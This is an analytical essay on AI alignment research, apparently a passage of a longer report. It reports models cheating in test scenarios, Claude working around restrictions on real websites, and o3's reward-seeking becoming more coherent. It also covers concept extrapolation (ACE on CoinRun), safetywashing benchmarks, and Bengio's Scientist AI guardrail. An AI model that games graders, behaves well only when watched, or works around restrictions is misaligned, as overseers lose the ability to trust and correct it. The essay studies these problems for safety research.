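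The o3 experiment did not vary the number of environments, so it cannot test the prediction. A direct test would train some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, using the same amount of computation for each copy, then measure their causal knowledge and their gap in favour of the grader. If the two rose together, researchers would still need to check whether better grading could stop that from happening.

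### Cheating rates in released models

Companies apply safety training before they release a model, so the behaviour of unfinished versions of o3 is a poor guide to how often released models depart from instructions. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, part of which records how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Three other OpenAI models had the next-lowest rates, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

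The models with the lowest cheating rates are among the most capable, which is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models cheat more. This does not show that capability prevents cheating, because the companies that make these models differ in how they grade training tasks, how much reinforcement learning they use and how much effort they put into safety training. A company with more money can also afford both a stronger model and better safety training. Rates vary widely even among Google's models, and the tracker lists Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

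Skill can also directly affect how often a model cheats. Suppose two models each cheat on half the tasks where they get stuck, and never otherwise. If the weaker one gets stuck on 60% of tasks and the stronger one on 6%, their cheating rates will be 30% and 3%, although they are equally willing to cheat. On harder tasks, the stronger model's rate would rise. A strong model may also be better at recognising a test, or at cheating without being detected.

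Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences. On Anthropic's Siren test, Claude Mythos 5 improperly used the tempting material in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7% and Mythos 5.2 in 1.6%, according to The Free Press Journal. The Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6%. Misbehaviour fell with each version, but Anthropic changed the models' training as well as their abilities. Anthropic also concedes that the test does not measure risk in real use, because the company deliberately made the boundaries weak.

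Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar, says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. With a hundred opportunities a day, an agent would cheat about once a day at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and about four times at Claude Fable 5.2's.

Such behaviour also occurs outside artificial tests. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. A model that works around a restriction must at least register that something is in its way, but it may treat the restriction as a technical fault and not predict that anybody would object. These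 incidents are therefore weaker evidence of disregard than cases in which a model makes a promise and knowingly breaks it. They also provide no rate for comparing models.

### Whether errors become more coherent

Someone worried about wrong goals will want to know whether a model's failures all push in the same direction. Imagine two assistants that should start a video call at noon. One always starts it 30 minutes late. The other is as likely to start it 30 minutes early as 30 minutes late. The average squared error is 900 in both cases, and statisticians divide it into two parts:

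average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter. The first assistant's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance. A model that competently pursues a wrong goal should resemble the first, because its failures consistently further that goal.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies this division to language models. It has a model attempt the same task repeatedly and defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

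If that is right, it weakens one part of the common-cause claim, because better knowledge helps a model pursue a wrong goal only if the model sticks to the goal long enough to use that knowledge. But incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, and this share can rise while bias remains a serious problem. Suppose a small model's error consists of 50 units from bias and 50 from variance, while a larger model's error on a harder task consists of 40 from bias and 160 from variance. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but the error from bias falls only from 50 units to 40. The measure also averages over many kinds of failure, so a consistent fault that appears in only a few situations will barely affect it.

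Reward-seeking looks like a fault of this consistent kind. If a broken promise counts as an error of 1 and a kept promise as 0, a model that breaks its promise with probability p has a squared error of p² from bias plus p(1 − p) from variance, so the share due to variance is 1 − p. For the copies of o3 that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, this share fell from 60% in the early version to 13% in the late one. On this test, further reinforcement learning made the model's dishonesty more coherent. The test was short, however, so the finding that incoherence grows with long reasoning and many actions might still apply to the same model on longer work.

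Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly as if they were motivated to perform well in training and evaluations. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research takes a similar view in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He doubts that recent incidents come from models with lasting secret plans. But he says that a model with a real long-term objective could behave exactly like one that was only trying to pass a test, and that this ambiguity will matter more as companies train models on much longer tasks.

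The o3 experiment cannot resolve that ambiguity, because its definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to protect some further aim, for example by giving their developers no cause to retrain them. While a grader is watching, both kinds will respond in the same way to a change in what they believe it wants. But the second kind has no reason to keep pleasing a grader once no grader can affect anything it cares about.

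## Stuart Armstrong's argument that generalising values also adds capability

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later of the company Aligned AI, thinks that most alignment failures are cases where a model's goal does not extend to new situations as its developers intended. One example is a model that pleases its grader only while the grader is watching. Armstrong wants researchers to work directly on extending human values to new situations, even though he expects this work to make AI systems more capable as well. He thinks work on capability will probably do little for their values. His argument is the most developed form of the research spillover claim.

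### Features that stop fitting the world

People define goals in terms of features, which are useful ways of describing the world, rather than in terms of atoms. "Increase human happiness", for example, refers to the features "human" and "happiness". Which features are useful depends on the purpose. In Armstrong's example, a wandering doctor may divide rocks only into pretty and boring ones, while a geologist has many more features for rocks and fewer for illnesses. A feature can also define a goal without being enough to reach it. The score in Pac-Man defines an objective, but nobody could play the game knowing only the score.

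Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for when a model's features stop fitting the world. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest those surgeons for killing their patients.

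Happiness can splinter in the same way. Suppose an AI learns about happiness from people who smile, say they are happy and have raised levels of certain hormones, always all three together. Let S, R and H stand for the smile, the report and the hormones, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The AI could then score happiness as

a × S + b × R + c × H, where a + b + c = 1

and fit its training data perfectly with any weights at all, since S, R and H are always equal. (The formula adapts one that Armstrong wrote for telling red cubes from blue eggs.) The AI then meets a waiter who is smiling through a miserable shift. Now S is 1 while R and H are 0, so the score is simply a, and nothing in training determined a.

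A system can also cause the splintering itself. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong describes an AI that gets its reward from images in which smiling people have "happy" written across them and the others have "sad". The AI later learns to change the text, so it can write "happy" over a frowning face and separate two features that had always gone together. Armstrong sees gains in capability generally as changes in a system's picture of the world. He expects the result to go badly wrong if the goal keeps its old definition while that picture changes.

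One critic wanted to distinguish splintering from distribution shift. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will misclassify a white cat because its surroundings have changed, even though its features have not. Splintering happens when a system revises its own features. The distinction matters for prevention, because developers can control a system's surroundings to prevent distribution shift and its revisions to prevent splintering. Armstrong was more interested in what a system should do once it is in trouble, and he treats both as degrees of one problem.

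Armstrong uses "empirical generalisation" to mean updating one's picture of the world so that one can still predict and influence it. Value generalisation means extending human values correctly to situations unlike any seen before. A system that only has to predict the waiter's tips can keep "smile" as a feature and ignore happiness. If its job is to make people happy, it has to determine what "happy" refers to now that smiles no longer reliably indicate mood. A system playing a boat-racing game might discover that spinning in circles forever earns the most points. Empirical generalisation could stop at that discovery, but value generalisation would also have to recognise that the designers did not want this behaviour.

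### From extending values to greater capability

The argument that Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, published in August has five steps:

1. Alignment requires an AI to extend human values to situations that nobody has met before.
2. The AI must adopt the extended values as its goals. Working out what people would have wanted is not enough.
3. To extend a value, the AI must learn which features accompany it and how each of them can be changed.
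4. The same procedure works for any instrumental goal, meaning a goal that serves some further goal, as earning money usually does.
5. Research that makes AI good at extending values will therefore also make it more capable.

Armstrong supports the opening step by arguing that narrower safety methods need the same ability. For example, researchers have designed systems that are indifferent to being switched off. Such a system won't stop anyone from pressing its off button, but it also has no reason to protect the button and might melt it down to make a commemorative coin. Another method relies on feedback from well-informed people who are under no pressure. But if a child were in danger and there was no time to explain, the parent would want the AI to apply pressure. Deciding which pressure is acceptable takes the kind of judgement that the feedback was supposed to provide.

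These examples show that simple rules leave gaps, but not that an AI must be able to fill every gap, since in many situations it could stop and ask. Armstrong counts being able to recognise an unfamiliar situation that matters for values as the first stage of value generalisation, which makes his opening step easier to accept but also less demanding. He concedes that treating so many problems as one is a judgement call, and he considers it the crux of his plan.

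The argument depends mostly on the third step. Smiling is associated with feeling happy, certain hormones, changes in the brain and what people say about their mood. To get from "smiling" to "happiness", a system has to learn how these are related and which can change without the others. For example, a photographer can produce a smile by asking for one, and a drug might raise the hormones without making anybody's life better. Armstrong also suggests treating it as a warning sign when one interpretation of the goal suddenly becomes very easy to satisfy, because that interpretation is probably a poor substitute for the real goal. But a system can apply this test only if it has some idea of how to satisfy each interpretation. To reject a world of people with permanently fixed smiles, it has to know roughly how to bring that world about.

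This is causal knowledge, and Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model is enough to plan for any goal defined on the variables it covers. The fourth step of the argument is that the method of acquiring this knowledge can also be reused. For example, a shop's smiling customers, good reviews and repeat visits might always go together until the manager starts offering discounts for good reviews. A method that could tell which of these signs still indicates future sales would be as useful to the shop as to an AI that cares about the customers' happiness. Armstrong intends to look for ways to extend values without adding this capability, but he is not optimistic.

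Unlike the AI, the shop can check its results by counting its takings. Where such a check exists and mistakes do little harm, trial and error may already be enough, so a method for extending values would add most to capability where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Some of what a system needs may also be specific to values, such as knowledge of how people revise their moral views. The argument gives good reason to expect some gain in capability but does not establish how large it would be.

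### Whether capability returns the favour

Armstrong claims that empirical generalisation, by contrast, will probably not help with value generalisation. Part of his reasoning is that scientists can discard concepts. They refined the concept of heat, but they abandoned vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, and lost nothing by it. An AI with the goal of avoiding human suffering can't simply discard the concept of suffering. It may learn to predict people's behaviour from their neurons without using the concept, but its goal would still need a replacement for "suffering".

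A system with unlimited data and computation could answer every empirical question and still face moral choices, because observation does not settle questions of value in the way it settles questions of fact. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy* discusses whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and suggests there is probably no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to the case. Even people who share a value system might refine its concepts differently and reach different verdicts. Such extensions can still succeed. Armstrong's favourite example is how the declaration that all men are created equal led to votes for women, which its writers did not intend.

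All this makes a good case that generalising values is harder than generalising about the world. But progress on empirical generalisation could still help with values. On Armstrong's own account, a system has to learn a great deal about the world before it can extend a value, and better empirical generalisation would supply that knowledge.

In 2022, Stuart Armstrong came close to saying that capability helps an AI generalise values correctly. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to fill the universe with such videos, because that fits its data perfectly. But Armstrong told AXRP that a system with a good model of the world should also find it fairly easy to think of the alternative, that the videos show the happiness of real people. He believed this strongly but had not proved it. He also thought that most of the problem was solved once the right interpretation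 was among the candidates, which would mean that capability helps with most of the problem.

Whatever asymmetry remains depends on the second step. Like Bensinger's genie, a capable AI may know what people mean by happiness and not care. Armstrong's claim is therefore more plausible in a narrower form, in which greater capability improves a system's understanding of human values without giving it a reason to act on them.

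Millidge would dispute even this narrower claim, and doubts in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that an AI's alignment would fall behind as it improves itself. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey both the meaning of their words and their actual preferences to a computer, which they could not do ten years earlier. Much of that change came from general progress in language models, so capability gains have already helped alignment to some extent. But refuting the narrower claim would require getting a system to adopt people's preferences, not just conveying them to it.

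A reader of Armstrong's posts argued that generalising capabilities and generalising values are different, even if the two are strongly correlated at present, and that Armstrong's research was unlikely to add much capability. Armstrong agreed that capability does not automatically bring good values, since that is the problem he wants to solve. He could also accept that values do not automatically bring capability, but he feared that an explicit method for extending values, which he thinks alignment needs, was much more likely to do so.

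Neither of them offered an estimate, and the answer probably depends on what the research involves. Training a model on records of people reasoning about unfamiliar moral problems might change its behaviour without improving it much at other tasks. Armstrong considers such records useful but says they are not the plan. He wants algorithms that recognise when a situation is new in a way that matters and then select the concepts that apply to it. They would be modelled on what human experts do without putting it into words. Such algorithms would be useful for nearly any kind of work, so his fear about added capability fits his plan better than the reader's optimism does.

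### The ACE algorithm on CoinRun

Armstrong and four colleagues had tested an early method of this kind by 2023. In *CoinRun*, they applied a program called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to the game in which agents learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. After ordinary training, the ACE agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right, saved images from the first 50 time steps and received no information about reward. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

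New images can help even without rewards attached, because they show which features can vary separately. Armstrong explained this with pictures of one digit above another. In training, a zero above a zero is labelled "zero", and a one above a one is labelled "one". People see two features, but there are hundreds, because the label could also be based on any curve of either digit. An image of a zero above a one shows that the top and bottom digits can differ, so they are worth treating separately. Similarly, a level with the coin in the middle shows that the coin isn't always at the end of the level.

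The researchers built two agents from the hypotheses. The prudent agent maximised the average of the two hypotheses and had no human help. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, one typical of each hypothesis, and picked the one that showed the real goal, which provided a single bit of information. That agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. The table shows how the agents did on 50,000 different levels.

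| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the crude baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Crude baseline that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% | none |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Most of the ACE agent's improvement seems to come from a better choice of goal. In one level, the ordinary agent passed the coin and jumped up and down against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another, the coin lay just in front of some monsters. The ordinary agent stayed stuck on the left, but the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. An agent pursuing the coin doesn't need to get past the monsters, so this doesn't show greater skill.

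The ACE agent may also have become more competent, because it practised on the new kind of level and the ordinary agent did not. This practice was only 0.05% as long as the original training of 200 million time steps, which is probably too little to teach an agent much about avoiding monsters. A fair control would have given the ordinary agent the same extra practice with a reward for going right, but the researchers reported no such control. They also gave no score for an agent trained from the start with coins in random places, so it is unclear how much of the original failure ACE removed.

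Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues reduced the same failure by moving the coin during training, so that the reward distinguished between the two goals. ACE needed no reward in the new levels, but it had to explore them first, and its best result required consulting a person. Exploring is harmless in a video game, but elsewhere a mistake in the first unfamiliar situation may already do damage. Armstrong regards asking a human as a stopgap for systems much less intelligent than people.

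The prudent agent also succeeds partly because the game often lets an agent both get the coin and reach the end. When AXRP's interviewer raised the case of two exactly opposite interpretations, which average to zero, Armstrong conceded that combining them cautiously would not work. He hoped to exclude most such cases on other grounds, for instance because human values rarely reverse for no reason.

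The spillover claim depends more on how general ACE is than on how well the agent plays the game. ACE treats a goal like any other label. In another demonstration, all the smiling faces in the training data had a red bar under them and all the frowning ones had a blue bar. ACE separated expression from colour, although colour is by far the simpler feature. Franklin and colleagues recall a medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting the chest drains used to treat them. A tool that separated the two would make a better medical product even if it did nothing for alignment. This supports the fourth step of Armstrong's argument on a small scale. But he also points out that a well-trained image model could probably solve such problems just by seeing enough pictures, so a tool like ACE may add only modest capability where data are plentiful.

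### Starting while models are weak

Armstrong expects the research to increase capability, and he argues for doing it early because work that starts late may not be ready in time. An increase in capability also does less harm while models are weak and easy to control, and developers can build value generalisation into a new system more easily than they can add it to a finished one. He also expects tests to be more informative on limited systems, because the capacity to deceive is likely to grow with other abilities.

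Most of these reasons assume that today's models are still weak at what Armstrong calls strong generalisation, the ability to plan and act in new situations without losing track of the objective. He believes that language models lack this ability and probably won't develop it. To illustrate this, he gave one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models a disguised version of the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a man seized one of his "fellows" by the neck and argued that this small, pale and rather stupid creature was not human. The model recognised the story but still identified the creature as human.

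Armstrong admits that the question's wording was meant to mislead, and many human readers would be misled by it too. A single trick question is weak evidence that models are generally unable to handle novelty, and AI's recent results in mathematics are evidence against this. Models may still be much worse at handling novelty in areas such as values, where answers can't be checked exactly.

Armstrong argues that if he is wrong about language models, and they are going to acquire strong generalisation anyway, his research adds less danger and becomes more urgent. That is reasonable, but the capability of current models also removes much of the safety that an early start was supposed to provide. Anyone who starts now must either experiment on small models and hope that the results carry over, or add value generalisation to models that are already powerful, which Armstrong wanted to avoid. A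 modest improvement in how a very capable system handles new situations could also matter more than a large improvement in a weak one.

### A company or open research

Armstrong also argues that if value generalisation turns out to be revolutionary and dangerous, a company is the better place to develop it. A company can keep its methods secret or patent them, then sell or license them on conditions to an organisation it trusts. He says academic papers tend to go unread, or other people take the parts that add capability and leave the rest. A company could also release the new capability and the alignment method together, so that the first AI systems with strong generalisation would have good values and the early profits would go to people who care about safety.

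Armstrong says that the commercial route "weakly dominates" the research route, meaning it is at least as good in every respect. Open research has the advantages of outside scrutiny and greater trust. Armstrong replies that the need for secrecy reduces these advantages, but it does not remove them. ACE shows the harm secrecy does. The results are public but the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot examine why it worked or look for cases in which it would fail. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with his wish to sell the resulting systems widely, because every customer would get the added capability along with the values.

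The case for a company depends on value generalisation adding a lot of capability. If it adds little, as one reader expected, there is not much to hide, and open research regains most of its appeal.

Armstrong does not expect to be immune to commercial pressure. He expects to be tempted when an ethics board seems fussy and overcautious, and obeying it would cost him income he feels he has earned. He doesn't expect anyone to face an open choice between human survival and slightly higher profits. He would give the board ownership of the company's intellectual property and the power to block dangerous uses, and he would choose staff and investors who care about AI safety. But investors would still expect a profit, and he sees a warning in what happened at OpenAI in 2023. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he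 was back within days. A board has no real power if employees can continue the work at a partner company.

Armstrong proposes letting the board order a "pivot to immediate profit", in which the company would give up its dangerous long-term ideas and make money from the safer ones it had rejected along the way. He thinks this might earn more on average than speculative research, which would make the board's decision easier to accept. That may be true while nobody knows whether the research will succeed. But once it has, the dangerous method would probably be worth far more than the rejected ideas, and the people who built it would still know how it works.

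## Research and designs meant to separate understanding from danger

Armstrong doubts that anyone can extend human values to new situations without also making AI more capable, and plans for the consequences. Other researchers hope to avoid this trade-off. Some want safety research to focus on projects that don't increase general capability. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a system that understands the world but has no goals. Others accept that any system will misjudge some new situations, and try to make it stop or ask for help before acting.

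### Choosing research by its side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that greater intelligence can make a model safer or more dangerous. An agent with a better model of the world is more capable in general and less likely to cause harm by accident. But it is not necessarily honest or kind, and a malicious user can do more with it.

A method that raises a model's score on a safety test makes the model safer if its general abilities stay the same, but the overall effect is unclear if those abilities rise too. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the second kind of improvement a capabilities externality, a form of research spillover. They recommend measuring both how far a method advances its safety goal and how far it raises ordinary scores, such as image classification accuracy. Safety research should improve safety by more than general progress would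 have anyway.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without making the classifier more accurate. Truthfulness is a less clear case. It combines accuracy, honesty and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Every developer already works on accuracy, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on honesty and calibration.

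One objection is that some dangers appear only in capable systems, so safety researchers may have to build such systems to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on now, and that the rest of the field will develop capable systems anyway. This is a good answer for anomaly detection but a weaker one for value generalisation, which would fail their test if Armstrong is right about its side effects. If alignment also depends on work on value generalisation, following their advice would leave that work to people mainly interested in capability.

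### What safety benchmarks measured in 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled them so that each test had the same average and spread. As each model's capability score, they used the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models.

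Next, they compared how this score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the correlation between two capability tests averaged 0.68. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
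|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past its refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text adventure games | −0.50 |
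| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

More capable models were better at recognising what is right, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This fits the narrower version of Armstrong's claim, that capability improves a model's understanding of human values without giving it a reason to act on them. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between ethical knowledge and ethical behaviour, but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark. A correlation between rankings also does not measure the size of an effect, and MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models.

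The figures describe models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones. On Gray Swan's tracker, for example, the models that cheat least are among the most capable.

Nor does a correlation across models show what a particular method does to a particular model. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, illustrates the problem. It is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, and it has two parts:

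Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

If a model always reports the same confidence and is right with probability p, the refinement term of its Brier score is p(1 − p). A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but it has a better (lower) score of 0.09. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

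Researchers can still safely use the Brier score to compare two methods on the same model at the same accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept this but expect people to ignore such rules, as researchers did in earlier work on image recognition. They prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general capability, so a company could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

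### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known technique in this dispute, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers originally presented it as a way to align AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that people prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences over tasks such as summarising and programming can amount to making a model more intelligent. Benchmark results partly support this objection. MT-Bench scores correlate with capability about as strongly as capability tests correlate with one another, and some of the best models without chat training beat many models that had it.

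In one online discussion, a sceptic asked whether alignment was a separate subject, since GPT-4 did what users intended more often than GPT-3, mainly because of more computation. A defender answered that alignment concerns what an AI is trying to do. By this definition, faster chips improve capability but not alignment. The two were talking about different things. Extra computation had made GPT-4 more competent and better at understanding requests, but this does not show that its aims had changed.

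The defender also argued that companies could profit from AI without solving the problem of its motives. A very capable person with no compassion can run a business, and an AI like that would make money as long as its owners could control it. Human feedback has made chatbots more helpful and docile, but this effect may not hold in systems that can start and manage a company by themselves. Such a system might behave well only because it knows what its trainers reward.

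Human feedback is probably not the only cause of sycophancy, though critics sometimes blame it for that too. Ren and colleagues found almost the same relationship between capability and sycophancy in models without chat training (−0.66). However, chat models had calibration errors that were 11.5% higher on average.

Human feedback fails Hendrycks and Mazeika's test because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. Its overall effect is therefore uncertain and may not be harmful. That effect depends on how companies would have developed and sold language models without human feedback, which no benchmark can show. The correlations do show that a rise in preference scores is poor evidence of greater safety.

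### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would have knowledge but no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio compares it to the laws of physics, which determine what will happen but have no preference about it. The system could help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems and assist research on building more powerful ones safely. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

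*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in detail and gives a formal argument for its safety. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and may pick up human drives in the process. The Scientist AI would instead learn from text that software has first converted into statements known to be true. If a blog claims that a herb cures colds, for example, the converted data would record only that the blog made this claim on a certain date, which is true whether or not the herb works. Direct measurements, computed results and proved theorems could be recorded as facts.

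The system then has to explain the data. One possible reason for the blog's claim is that the herb cures colds, and another is that the blogger sells the herb. Training forces the system to consider the first explanation explicitly and give it a probability. Users can later ask whether the herb cures colds, instead of what somebody would write about it.

These probabilities are meant to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given the data and a starting assumption that favours simpler theories. The system is never rewarded for what happens after it answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. A forecaster rewarded for correct election forecasts might learn to publish forecasts that swing elections, but one trained only to explain a fixed set of records has no such incentive.

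Published forecasts can still affect elections. The 2025 proposal was to make predictions for an imaginary world in which the system did not exist or had no influence. A critic pointed out that people want predictions in order to act on them, so predictions about a world without the system would be less accurate in the real one. The 2026 design instead treats giving an answer as an intervention and lets the system predict the answer's effects.

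Any actions would come from separate software that people can inspect. Before this software released an answer or carried out a plan, the predictor would estimate how much doing so would raise the likelihood of harm compared with doing nothing. If the estimate exceeded a set threshold, the software would withhold the answer or block the plan.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which here means one that would make serious harm too likely even with this check in place:

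probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of performance on the training objective, among all the predictors that random initial weights could produce. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small but does not measure them, and the strength of the guarantee depends entirely on their values.

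In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) uses the board game Go to argue that R is small. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player must make 100 such moves, the chance of winning by random play is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Similarly, a predictor would have to give many well-coordinated false answers to cause a disaster that people were trying to prevent, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

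A single simple rule could produce all of the false answers, but the comparison assumes that each one is a separate coincidence. For example, one of Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulators would miss every danger that its human judges would miss, without any plan to cause harm.

### Whether the predictor reports what it believes

Rewarding good answers cannot by itself rule out an evaluation simulator. The Scientist AI would learn differently, but a similar ambiguity could arise over what "X is true" means. People select the plain facts in its data, so each one is both true and something people would confirm, and the predictor could learn either meaning.

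Bengio accepts that the system's answers might leave out some of what it has learned. In the worst case, he expects it to label a statement true only if people could have established it, and to treat the rest as unknown. But he argues that with enough data and computation, its confident answers would be reliable. For uncertain events such as future harm, users could ask whether the probability lies between 90% and 95%, a question with a definite answer. Omissions in the system's answers would then be tolerable, because the software would block any action that the predictor could not confidently classify as safe.

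This defence depends on the plain facts being correct. If people recorded foggy days as sunny, as the evaluator at the coastal station did, the predictor might learn their mistakes as part of what "sunny" means. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checking the data. Another difficulty is that intentions and future harms can never appear in the data as plain facts, so the predictor has to extend the meaning of "true" to them from other cases. The researchers assume it will do this correctly because real facts explain more than separate stories about each speaker. If the herb works, for instance, that one fact explains thousands of reports. The researchers have not proved this assumption and say it needs testing.

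When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he named the risk that the statements would drift from their ordinary meaning. He suggested comparing the system's use of language with that of a normal language model. This could reveal strange meanings, but it would not catch an error that both systems had learned from people.

Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that a network might also hold beliefs it cannot put into words. They argue that a hidden goal would have to either show up in the system's written explanations or cause the coordinated errors that their theorem makes unlikely. If the goal stayed out of the explanations, the defence would again depend on the unmeasured values of C and R.

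In online discussions of an earlier version of the idea, a supporter suggested that a Bayesian system would use many theories of harm and could act cautiously if even an unlikely one predicted disaster. One critic asked in reply how training could distinguish a model that correctly labels a strange plan safe from one that does so falsely. Another objected that one of the theories would be "predict harm whenever people would not understand the plan". A system that gave this theory much weight would block almost everything people could not already judge for themselves.

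The 2026 design also faces practical obstacles. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process data. But the design starts from an existing language model only in experiments, and the conversion of text into true statements is so far a list of requirements, not a working program. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports critics' concern that the approach may arrive too late because leading models advance so quickly and are so expensive to match.

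Wiblin also reports that Bengio has extended the design to capable agents and believes the extended version keeps the safety guarantees, but the formal argument of July 2026 covers only the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems built around the predictor. A predictor's knowledge can still be used to do harm even if the predictor has no goal. A company that wanted to maximise sales could ask an honest predictor which message would work best, then send that message even if it was alarming.

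### Stopping or asking in unfamiliar situations

Another research agenda is based on the view that distribution shift is unavoidable. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on clear worktops may later find a vase in its way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant. Developers could have people watch the robot constantly, but this becomes impractical with many robots. The aim is therefore to build agents that recognise when they are unsure, then ask for help or do something safe.

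An agent of this kind only has to realise that its owner might care about the vase, without knowing whether they do. But a new tablecloth is unfamiliar too, and a robot that stopped for every such change would rarely finish making coffee. To stop for the vase and not for the tablecloth, it needs some idea of what people value and which actions they could not undo. Caution therefore also requires understanding, though less than correct generalisation does.

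CoinRun shows how hard this recognition can be. Researchers gave agents the option of asking for help when the coin had moved from its usual place. Sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs failed to detect the change, probably because a screen with a moved coin looks much like any other screen. A crude rule that made the agent ask for help after a long time on a level without finishing it worked better. This rule works because CoinRun agents get stuck when the coin has moved, and it would not stop an agent that quickly did the wrong thing.

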